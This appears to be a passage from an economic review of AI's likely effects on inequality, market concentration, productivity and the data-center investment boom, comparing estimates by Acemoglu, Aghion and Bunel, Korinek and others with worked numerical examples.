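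Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may make it easy to substitute capital for labor but doubts that labor's share will fall to zero. Unless substitution is perfect, labor's share can reach zero only if capital grows without limit, which requires each new machine to earn enough to attract savers no matter how many already exist. Rapid progress makes this harder because last year's machines become obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want a 3 percent return, new machines must keep earning 33 percent of their price a year indefinitely.

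That is a demanding condition, but the machines in Korinek and Suh's model would meet it. They earn a 50 percent return, and raising their yearly loss of value from 10 to 30 percent slows growth from 18 to 8 percent without stopping it. The main uncertainty is whether returns could stay that high as land and energy ran short. Even Albrecht, the critic, allows that capital's share might reach 60 or 70 percent before it levels off. That would still be a large shift away from labor, which supports economists' high ranking of inequality among the risks.

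Trammell and Patel also assume that the rich save more and earn higher returns. A fortune that earns 7 percent a year ends up 2.6 times as large after 50 years as an equal one that earns 5 percent. Large investors can buy into private companies that are closed to most people, and these companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could give small savers equally good advice and make it easier to pool their money. Heirs often squander fortunes, but Trammell and Patel expect the rich to prevent this with trusts that limit what heirs can spend.

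Even without this premise, if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. That is far above the highest on record, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. Differences in saving rates and returns would raise the coefficient further.

Finally, the argument assumes weak taxation. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi expects that voters who still controlled their governments would demand massive redistribution, and points out that a very small tax could support everyone in such a rich world. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should become easier in one respect, since governments would no longer need to reward hard work. But they worry that owners would move their capital abroad, and that a government with robot soldiers would have less reason to listen to its people.

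thezvi's larger criticism is of something the essay takes for granted, that people would still own the capital and that the law would still protect them once AI surpassed them at everything. Without that, the division of wealth among humans would hardly matter. thezvi also sees little wrong with some people owning galaxies if everyone else lives well, but accepts that people have good reason to fear the power that great wealth can buy.

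### Remedies and timing

The best-known remedy, a universal basic income, does not by itself change the gap in dollars. If one person has $20,000 and another has $200,000, giving both $10,000 still leaves them $180,000 apart. Growiec and colleagues therefore stress that a basic income's effect on inequality depends on who pays for it.

They are more hopeful about universal basic capital, which would give everyone shares in companies. The payments would grow with the capital stock. But people could not be allowed to sell their shares, or ownership would soon become concentrated again.

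Trammell and Patel favor a high, progressive and worldwide tax on capital. Albrecht objects that workers would pay for it. If savers insist on a 5 percent return after tax, a 50 percent tax means an investment must earn 10 percent before tax. Nobody will then build a factory that earns 7 percent, and workers end up with less equipment and lower wages. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their money to another country, but they could still spend the money instead of investing it.

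How much this matters to workers depends on how far automation has gone. Wages make up most of income today, so a small percentage fall in wages can cancel out a large transfer. At a capital share of 91 percent, a 10 percent tax on capital income would raise about as much as all wages, as long as the tax base did not shrink much. Albrecht is mainly concerned with an economy like today's, and Trammell and Patel with a highly automated one, so their disagreement is partly about timing.

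The economist Tom Holden suggested taxing consumption instead. In an addition to their essay, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. But the tax would leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, with the same few people. A tax on land and other natural resources would not discourage investment either, since taxing land does not reduce its supply. However, it could raise no more than those resources earn, currently about 5 percent of income outside cities.

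Some economists propose taxing the use of AI models, for example by charging for each token (a small chunk of text that a model processes). Growiec and colleagues expect such a tax to work well early on, when a few AI companies may collect large profits. In their model, AI software later becomes so plentiful that its share of income falls toward zero, and that income goes to the owners of chips and robots instead. A government that relied on a token tax would then have to replace it with a tax on hardware.

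The case for acting early is strongest for policies that spread ownership of capital. Korinek and Lee Lockwood describe universal basic capital as insurance against uncertainty about how AI will develop, and people have to buy insurance before they know the outcome. A public fund that bought a tenth of the shares in AI companies now would lose money if the shares fell, but it would collect a tenth of the profits if AI came to dominate the economy. Another reason to act early, from Trammell and Patel, is that higher returns let investors shift capital to low-tax countries faster. At a return of 5 percent, an investor who puts all new investment in a low-tax country takes around a decade to hold twice as much capital there as in a high-tax country. At 100 percent, it takes less than a year. The country that attracted the most capital might also outgrow the rest of the world and have no reason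 to join a tax agreement.

Economists who expect slower change think preparing for the extreme case can do harm. Albrecht argues that governments can keep using wage subsidies and education while labor still earns a substantial share of income, and that taxing capital heavily in those years would hurt the people the tax was supposed to help. The lack of major disruption in the labor market so far doesn't show which view is right, because in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the difference between modest and extreme change appears after 2027.

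## Market concentration

Even if capital's share of income rises, workers can live better as long as the things they buy become much cheaper. Whether prices fall that much depends on competition, because a company without serious rivals can use AI to cut its costs without lowering its prices.

### Concentration, market power and political power

An industry is concentrated if a few firms make most of the sales. Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price well above its cost without losing its customers. Firms in equally concentrated industries can have different amounts of market power. Suppose two firms each have half of a market, and serving a customer costs $10 a month. If customers will switch to save a dollar, neither firm can charge much more than $10. If switching is $30 worth of trouble for each customer, a firm can charge almost $40 even if its rival charges $10.

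The market for AI models was concentrated, but developers had little market power. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) put products based on OpenAI's models at 69 percent of generative AI spending at the end of 2023. Yet many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

Political power is the ability to shape what governments do. Profits from market power can help a company buy it, but one that sells at cost can also have it if a government can't function without its product. Korinek and Vipra worry most about a future in which AI can do any work. The market for AI models would then be the entire economy, and whoever controlled it would have influence far beyond business.

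### Why AI may end up with few firms

Training a leading model is expensive, but running another copy is cheap. If training costs $1 billion and serving a customer costs $20 a year, a firm with 10 million customers needs $120 from each to break even. A firm with 100 million needs only $30, so it can undercut the smaller firm and still make a profit.

Training costs have risen quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing behind Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023 and that such spending grows 3.09-fold each year. At that rate, one model would cost about $350 billion by 2030. The number of firms that can survive depends on whether revenue keeps up. If customers pay $12 billion more than it costs to serve them and each model costs $1 billion to train, the market can support 12 firms. If training costs triple while that surplus doubles, it can support eight.

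Newcomers also struggle to get chips and staff. One estimate from early 2024 put Nvidia's share of the market for data center graphics chips at 98 percent. Experienced researchers like to work where they have plenty of computing power, so a new firm has to pay extra to hire them away from the leading firms.

Many AI developers depend on cloud companies that are also their investors. In 2024, Microsoft had invested almost $14 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft was also developing rival models, so it could have used its position to severely damage OpenAI's business. But such ties can also lower prices, because a single company adds only one profit margin, while two separate companies would each add their own.

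More users also generate more training data, which can improve a model and attract still more users. However, user data is not the main source of improvement, and people gain little when others join the same chatbot, unlike on a social network. Korinek and Vipra describe another feedback loop, specific to AI, in which the developer with the best model uses it to build the next one faster. For example, if the leader's AI doubles the speed of its research while a rival's weaker AI increases the rival's speed by only half, the lead grows each year by six months of ordinary progress. The lead stops growing if further progress becomes hard enough.

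Despite the pressures toward concentration, rivals have so far caught up with the market leader. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Customers also had a free alternative in Meta's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

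### When prices don't follow costs

One participant at the Clark Center's October 2025 conference pointed out that optimists about AI usually assume prices will fall along with costs. If AI makes almost everything cheap to produce and prices fall too, people can work less and consume as much as before, even if demand for their labor collapses. But with monopoly pricing, they could lose their income while prices stay high.

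Suppose a worker earns $40,000 a year and buys 400 baskets of goods at $100 each. AI then cuts the cost of a basket to $20 and the worker's pay to $16,000. If competition pushes the price down to $20, the worker can buy 800 baskets, twice as many as before. If a monopoly charges $90, the worker can buy fewer than 180. The break-even price is $40, because pay has fallen by 60 percent and prices have to fall by at least as much. (Lower prices do nothing for people who have no income at all, so competition can't replace a safety net.)

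But lower pay also limits what the monopoly can charge, because it makes human labor a cheaper alternative to AI. If the original $100 consisted entirely of wages, workers paid 40 percent of their old wages could make the basket for $40. The monopoly would have to match that price, so workers would be no worse off than before. This is similar to the floor under wages in Restrepo's model. Workers lose only if making the basket without AI requires something that hasn't become cheaper, such as land or the time of better-paid colleagues.

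*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) builds this limit into a model of a country that buys its AI from a single foreign supplier. Firms in one sector adopt AI and stop employing unskilled workers. Those workers move into the rest of the economy, where each additional worker adds less output, so their wages fall. The supplier can charge each firm a usage fee on every unit it produces and an access fee for using AI at all.

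For a hypothetical example, suppose a unit takes one hour of skilled work at $30 and two hours of unskilled work at $10, or $50 in total. AI can replace the unskilled hours at a true cost of $1, and the unskilled wage then falls to $7. A firm that went back to human labor would pay $14 for the two hours, so the supplier can charge at most $14 per unit. If it adds an access fee φ to a firm's other fixed costs F, the highest usage fee becomes

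p = m × (F/(F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s,

where m is the cost of a unit made without AI at the new wages ($44), s is the cost of the skilled labor in it ($30), and σ is the elasticity of substitution between different firms' products. Athey and Scott Morton call this limit the adoption frontier. If σ is 3 and the access fee equals a firm's other fixed costs, the highest usage fee is $1.11.

The table shows how much an unskilled worker can buy after spending half of each paycheck on this sector's products. It holds the skilled wage, national income and other prices fixed.

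| | Usage fee | Cost per unit | Firms | Unskilled worker's purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | $50.00 | 100 | 100 |
| AI sold at cost | $1.00 | $31.00 | 100 | 89 |
| Monopoly, usage fee only | $14.00 | $44.00 | 100 | 75 |
| Monopoly, both fees | $1.11 | $31.11 | 50 | 75 |

Cheap AI makes the workers it replaces poorer, and monopoly pricing makes them poorer still. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm". In standard models, a higher price for a machine helps the workers it replaces, because firms hire some of them back. In their model, firms automate the work either completely or not at all, so a slightly higher fee for AI raises prices without bringing back any jobs.

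The last row shows why Athey and Scott Morton want regulators to control both fees. Capping the usage fee at $1.11 would bring it almost down to cost, but the supplier could recover its profit through the access fee. That fee doubles each firm's fixed costs, so only half as many firms survive, and the loss of variety cancels the benefit of lower prices.

The fees also leave the country, which lowers national income and usually hurts skilled workers as well. In the United States, home to the leading developers, much of the profit would stay in the country, and the government could tax it to compensate workers. But Athey and Scott Morton warn that concentrated ownership, even by domestic firms, may give the owners enough political power to make such redistribution harder.

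Lehr and Restrepo (2025) reach a partly different conclusion about what a socially minded AI company should charge. They find that prices close to cost are best for overall welfare, but that a company mainly concerned with protecting jobs should at first charge even more than a profit-seeking one. High prices protect workers if they delay automation, but mostly do harm once firms have automated, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model. Because that model assumes a monopoly, it shows how much damage a monopoly could do but not how likely one is to form.

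### Competition in late 2026

Prices in 2026 showed no sign of a monopoly. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the reductions. OpenAI announced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in June and cut its price by 80 percent five weeks later. Without the cut, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek would have been better value. By the end of September, OpenAI's larger Sol models were 75 percent cheaper than in June. On September 22, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense management company Ramp, said in *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) that the price war was reducing both companies' ability to profit from AI.

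Falling prices don't rule out market power, because costs may be falling too. Both companies said they were passing on savings from greater efficiency. If the cost of running a model falls from $10 to $2 and its price from $15 to $7, the price has more than halved, but customers now pay 3.5 times the cost instead of 1.5 times.

Customers' behavior is better evidence. According to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 52 percent of businesses that pay OpenAI or Anthropic pay both, and 43 percent of Anthropic's customers switched from another AI vendor. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, when 34.4 percent of businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI. The Decoder cautions that these figures cover mostly American firms and count how many pay for AI, not how much they spend.

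The leading models are also close in quality. Woolf considers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comparable to Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which came out two days earlier. In May, the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026.

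Having competitors only a few months behind limits what the leaders can charge for routine work, since many customers don't need the newest model. The limit is weaker for customers whose own rivals have the best model. In July, Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reported that cheaper Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses using OpenAI or Anthropic, which helped explain why there had been no broad price cuts. OpenAI's 80 percent price cut came at the end of that month.

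Building the computing capacity behind AI is becoming more expensive. *The Epoch Brief* reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in 2023, and that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply. Developers can therefore compete hard while chipmakers or cloud companies earn large margins. If a developer pays $8 for computing that costs $3 to provide and sells the result for $9, it earns only $1, but the customer still pays three times the underlying cost.

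A price war can also end in monopoly. Korinek and Vipra note that many digital platforms competed fiercely and lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. A developer that charges only what its model costs to run never recovers the cost of training it. Unless training becomes much cheaper, prices will eventually have to rise above running costs or some developers will have to drop out. So while the price cuts of 2026 are good evidence that no company dominates the market yet, they are weak evidence that no company will dominate it later.

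### When to intervene

The case for early antitrust action rests largely on the history of those platforms. Participants at the Clark Center's conference sensed that regulators, especially in Europe, felt they had missed their chance to act in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Several participants wanted regulators to watch "mergers lite", such as partnerships and joint ventures, as closely as full mergers. In one such deal in 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid it $650 million for a license. Korinek and Vipra think authorities would do better with stronger powers to block acquisitions beforehand, because a court that undoes a merger can't take back the trade secrets the buyer has learned.

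Governments could also set rules before a merger or an abuse occurs. They could require common technical standards that make switching easier, or forbid AI companies from favoring some customers over similar ones, as American law does with electricity suppliers. They could make companies share data, although this would conflict with privacy law. Fee limits like those Athey and Scott Morton consider could weaken the incentive to develop better models if they cut profits too far. Detailed rules also burden small companies most, so they can reduce the competition they are meant to protect.

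The best argument for waiting is how quickly the market has changed. Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a company has to meet certain criteria for three years before regulators can designate it a "gatekeeper" with special obligations. A regulator who began counting OpenAI's three years in September 2023 would have seen Anthropic overtake it among American businesses before they ended. Waiting does little harm while rivals stay close and customers can leave easily. But the harm could be great if AI-assisted research let one developer get far ahead, because open standards and shared data would not give its rivals an equally good model.

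Korinek and Vipra warn that competition can lead developers to cut corners on safety, and that open-weight models, though excellent for competition, may become too dangerous to release. They argue that governments may have to give up some competition to protect people if the dangers become severe enough.

The conflict between coordinated AI slowdowns and antitrust law has already reached the courts. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the companies, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own but argue that antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to do so. Stan (2026), in *The AI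 slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that Amodei had written that such coordination would need an antitrust waiver, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said the company would not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

An economist who worries mainly about market power will see an agreement among AI companies to slow development as a cartel. But if each company takes risks that would harm everyone else, competition makes the problem worse, and a joint slowdown could be worth what it costs subscribers. A government could let the companies coordinate on safety while still forbidding them to discuss prices. Subscribers would probably still end up paying more than they would without a slowdown, since several of the price cuts in 2026 came with new models.

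## Disappointing productivity and the investment boom

A monopoly could keep most people from sharing in AI's gains, but the gains may also be small. Economists treat small gains from AI as a risk, even though a disappointing invention usually does little harm because people stop buying it. One reason is that companies may replace workers with AI that is barely cheaper, which leaves little gain to compensate those workers. Another is that investors and governments may have committed money expecting much larger gains.

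Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for machines that are just good enough to replace people but barely raise productivity. Suppose a firm replaces 100 employees who cost $60,000 a year each with software that costs $55,000 a year per job. The firm saves $500,000 a year. If the best jobs the workers can then find pay $45,000, they lose a total of $1.5 million a year, and the country is $1 million a year poorer. If the software cost only $10,000 a year per job, the firm would save $5 million a year, more than three times the workers' losses.

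### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) makes the best-known case for a small productivity gain from AI. The calculation uses Hulten's theorem. When a task becomes cheaper, total factor productivity rises by the percentage saved multiplied by the task's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 5 percent of GDP and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 1 percent fewer resources. The theorem is accurate for small changes, but a very large saving changes how much people spend on the task, and therefore its share of GDP.

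Acemoglu bases his estimate of how much work is exposed to AI on a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate more than 19,000 work tasks. He counts a task only if AI, with better software built around it, could affect more than half of the activities in it, and he weights occupations by their total pay. By this measure, exposed tasks account for 20 percent of GDP.

For many of these tasks, AI would cost more than it saves. A study of computer vision, software that interprets images, found that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of exposed tasks. Acemoglu applies that figure to all AI because he has no estimate for other kinds. On that assumption, the tasks affected within ten years make up 4.6 percent of GDP.

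The savings come from two experiments. Professionals finished writing tasks 40 percent faster with ChatGPT, and customer support staff worked 14 percent faster with an AI assistant, for an average of 27 percent. Acemoglu treats this as a saving on labor only. Labor accounts for 53.5 percent of costs in the exposed industries, so the total saving is 14.4 percent. Multiplying everything together gives

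0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066.

TFP would therefore be 0.66 percent higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The estimate in a draft from earlier in 2024 was 0.71 percent because it used a labor share of 57 percent.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is probably too high, because both experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Keeping service records is easy because anyone can check whether the records are right. Diagnosing a patient or hiring an employee is hard, because success depends on context and nobody can measure it quickly. He classifies about 27 percent of the exposed work as hard and assumes that AI will save only a quarter as much there, which lowers the total to 0.53 percent. He acknowledges that this assumption is a guess, because AI had hardly touched such work. He expects GDP to rise more than TFP, by between 0.9 and 1.6 percent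 over the decade, because higher productivity also makes it worthwhile to add capital.

Some of that growth could leave people worse off. In one experiment, college students valued their use of TikTok and Instagram at $53 a month on average, but would have paid $19 a month to get everyone in their social network off the platforms. Acemoglu calculates that if AI raised GDP by 2 percent through new business of this kind, welfare would fall by 0.72 percent, though he calls the estimate very speculative.

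The calculation leaves out useful new products and new tasks for people. It also leaves out faster scientific progress, which Acemoglu thought unlikely to have large effects within ten years.

### Why other estimates are ten times higher

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and get a gain of 6.8 percent. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares both estimates with three six-year scenarios from Korinek and colleagues.

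| Estimate | Exposed share of work | Share worth automating | Labor saving | Labor share | Total TFP gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.535 | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 6.8% | 0.68 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.7% | 0.12 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 3.1% | 0.51 |
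| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 13.4% | 2.10 |

(Korinek and colleagues measure savings on a logarithmic scale, on which 0.80 means that costs fall by 55 percent.)

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is about ten times Acemoglu's because all four of their inputs are larger. Their exposed share is 3 times his, their share worth automating 2.2 times, their saving 1.5 times and their labor share 1.07 times, and these ratios multiply to about 10. The approximation in Hulten's theorem matters much less. In the extreme scenario, multiplying the four inputs gives 14.4 percent, while the full model gives 13.4 percent.

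Acemoglu's weakest input is the share worth automating, because he gets 23 percent by assuming that AI will not get any cheaper for ten years. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about half. Their weakest input is exposure, which they put at 60 percent based on a study that rated occupations by the abilities they require, a much looser test than Acemoglu's. They then assume that all of this work would see the savings measured on tasks that suit AI unusually well, so they probably overstate the gain.

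Estimates from economists at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, fall in between. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, assume that AI saves 30 percent on exposed tasks. They expect 30 percent of American firms to use AI in their core business by 2034 if it spreads like electricity, and about 60 percent if it spreads like mobile phones. Under these assumptions, AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity, or output per hour, in the United States. In Italy and Japan, which have less finance and software, it adds 0.2 to 0.8 points.

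Labor productivity rises faster than TFP because it includes the effect of added capital. In Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), 0.4 to 0.9 points for labor productivity corresponds to 0.25 to 0.6 points for TFP. The same ratio would put the newer American range at roughly 0.3 to 0.9 points of TFP.

Unlike Acemoglu, the OECD economists also count the capital that AI saves. They reason that an accountant who finishes a report in 30 percent less time also needs a desk and a computer for less time. Counting this saving would by itself nearly double Acemoglu's result. But a firm gains from the free desk only if it puts someone else there or rents a smaller office.

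The highest estimates for current AI come from Anthropic, the company that sells Claude. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, reports that Anthropic used data on how people use Claude to estimate a productivity gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. People mostly bring Claude the tasks it is good at, so the data may overstate what AI would save on other tasks.

Budget planners have to choose among these estimates. With the capital share Acemoglu uses, a TFP gain of 6.8 percent would make GDP about 12 percent larger after ten years, while a gain of 0.66 percent would make it 1.2 percent larger. A government that collects $5 trillion a year and plans on the higher figure would expect an extra $600 billion a year, but would get $60 billion if Acemoglu is right.

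### Inputs from 2023

Much of Acemoglu's evidence describes AI that is more than three years old. The writers in the experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, and the exposure ratings cover what 2023 models could do with extra software. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that better algorithms triple models' efficiency every year. They add that new models can complete increasingly long software tasks.

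In the computer vision study's fastest scenario, costs halve every year and about 80 percent of exposed tasks become worth automating within ten years. An experiment with programmers found a saving of 56 percent, but Acemoglu left it out of his main estimate because the task suited AI so well. With those two figures, his formula gives 4.8 percent instead of 0.66. That estimate is still generous, because cheaper computing doesn't reduce what firms spend on preparing their data, connecting AI to their systems and checking its work.

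Even if AI did all the exposed work at no cost, it would save only 20 percent × 53.5 percent, or about 11 percent, of all costs. A much larger gain requires AI that can do far more of the economy's work.

Acemoglu agrees, and doubts that such AI is close. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June he still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent over ten years, with AI taking over about 5 percent of tasks. He said really large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". Two years earlier, when asked whether AI could make aging countries more competitive, he said it would have to automate about 40 percent of a typical worker's tasks, according to The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024). At the savings in his paper, that would raise TFP by 5.8 percent,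 which is close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

His recent arguments are mostly about reliability and adoption. In a July essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, translated into Chinese in Huxiu (2026), he expects AI to be able to take over less than 5 percent of work completely within ten years. He argues that AI does well in laboratory tests because their tasks are clearly defined, and compares it to speech recognition. The dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95 percent accurate in 1997, but consumers gained almost nothing from it for two decades because of corporate takeovers, poorly chosen markets and compatibility problems.

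In October, Acemoglu granted that current models have "impressive capabilities" but suspected that companies were building "distorted intelligence", which would malfunction more as people demanded more of it. Gans (2026) replied in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* that AI could be both superintelligent and distorted.

Economists now disagree mainly about how much checking AI's work needs. An exposure figure of 20 percent is far too low if firms can trust AI with most office work, but if people have to check every result, the savings will stay small in many jobs however capable the models become.

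### Gains that arrive late

So-so automation may raise productivity more over time. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm switches from a worker to a machine as soon as the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterward, because machines improve faster than people. In the industries Jones and Tonetti studied, the difference was at least 3 percentage points a year. If a task costs $100 at the switch and the machine's cost then falls by 3 percent a year, the task costs $74 ten years later.

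On this account, gains are normally small just after a job disappears and grow over the years. But the worker bears the loss immediately, and the gains may go to other people.

Firms may also need to reorganize before a new technology helps them. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a day. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10 percent, because official statistics mostly don't count the redesign as output. Two years later all 100 are back at their usual jobs and produce 125 units a day. Economists call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph.

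Electricity is the standard example of delayed productivity gains. Early electric factories kept the layout of older mills, with machines lined up along a central rotating shaft. In the 1910s, small motors finally let owners place each machine where it was most useful, which led to the assembly line. Aghion and Bunel put the delay at about 30 years. They count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that AI's gains should arrive within the next few years. Starting from ChatGPT's release instead would put the gains in the early 2050s.

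The J-curve doesn't clearly favor the optimists. Acemoglu uses it to argue that his own estimate is too high, citing research that predicted digital technology would have little effect on productivity for at least 20 years. The pattern is also hard to disprove, since anyone can attribute a lack of gains to firms still reorganizing. A fairer test would look at firms that have already rebuilt their work around AI, which should show gains first.

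How long the gains last depends on the kind of technology. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI to three inventions. The light bulb made work easier, but once every workplace had one, it stopped adding to growth. The dynamo, which generates electricity, kept improving and led to further inventions, so its effect lasted longer. The microscope made research itself more productive. The paper finds substantial evidence that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope.

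They also point out that today's growth rate includes fading gains from earlier computer technology, so growth will rise only if AI more than replaces those gains. According to Aghion and Bunel, American labor productivity grew 1.4 percent a year in 1984–1995, 2.2 percent in 1996–2007 and only 1.0 percent in 2008–2017. If AI added 0.8 percentage points while the older gains faded by the same amount, growth would not change. Many people would call that a disappointment, even though growth would have been lower without AI.

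### Productivity data in 2026

Official data don't yet show a large effect. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, find that American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The Fed economists nevertheless think large and lasting effects on productivity are likely. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, sees the beginnings of a small increase by November, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". (Jason Furman chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama.)

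Surveys of companies have been discouraging too. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey, mainly of large corporations, in which 80 percent saw no tangible effect of generative AI on company-wide earnings, although many had cut costs in some departments. Earnings are an imperfect measure of productivity. If every law firm halves the cost of a contract and competition halves the price, productivity has risen sharply but no firm earns more. The survey also predates the AI models of 2026.

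Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that US GDP rose at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second. Investment in computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4 percent. Part of the GDP growth comes from building data centers, so it is not good evidence that AI makes anyone more productive.

### The money at stake

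Furman puts American spending on data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, already a larger share than telecommunications companies spent in their boom of the late 1990s. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects a total of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). That would average 3.63 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent during its railroad, highway or telecommunications booms.

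Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the investment boom has changed the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The estimate is low because he assumes that three-quarters of the additional goods are imported, and imports don't count toward American GDP. The rise in share prices that came with the boom has also encouraged people to spend more. Together the two effects raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

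The boom has also taken resources from other industries. The economy was already near full employment, so extra demand from data centers pushed up interest rates. Private investment in everything else fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Spending on factory construction fell by 22 percent in a year, after adjusting for costs. If AI disappoints, part of the loss will be the homes and factories that companies would otherwise have built.

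The productivity forecasts show how much investors are counting on. Furman's figures imply an American GDP of about $34 trillion. Acemoglu's basic estimate is that AI will make GDP 1.16 percent larger after ten years, a gain of about $390 billion a year. Even if investors received all of it, they would earn less than 4 percent a year on an investment of $10.3 trillion, before allowing for chips that wear out or become obsolete. They could do better only by selling abroad or by capturing income that now goes to workers and other firms. Under Aghion and Bunel's estimate, the gain would be about $4 trillion a year, and investors would need only a fraction of it to earn an adequate return.

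Investors could lose money even if the optimists are right about productivity. In a price war like the one in 2026, most of the benefit may go to customers. The telecommunications boom ended in bankruptcies, but people kept using the cables. A data center boom would leave less behind, because chips become obsolete much sooner than cables.

### Borrowing and the risk of a crash

The damage from a fall in the value of AI investments depends on whether investors borrowed to buy them. If a fund buys $100 worth of shares with its own money and the price halves, the fund loses $50. If it borrowed $80 of the $100, it can repay only $50, and the lender loses $30. A bank with many such losses may stop lending to businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

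The AI boom increasingly relies on borrowed money. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) summarizes Van Nieuwerburgh's finding that companies are using forms of debt that hide the real risk. In late November 2026, Reuters reported that the Bank of England had called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

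In circular financing, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

Furman expects a reversal to do only moderate damage. The Fed's model implies that if the data center boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, "nothing resembling a recession". Furman warns that this is only one model. The simulation removes the boom's effects on spending and share prices but doesn't add the wave of defaults that the Bank of England warns about. A fall in share prices alone could also cause large losses, because seven companies account for about two-fifths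 of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release.

People in finance have become much more worried about AI. In the Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report, 87 percent of survey respondents named AI as a salient risk to the financial system and the wider economy, up from 50 percent in the spring, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026). A year earlier, the share was 30 percent, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025). The second most cited risk in the November 2026 report was a fall in the price of risky assets, at 52 percent.

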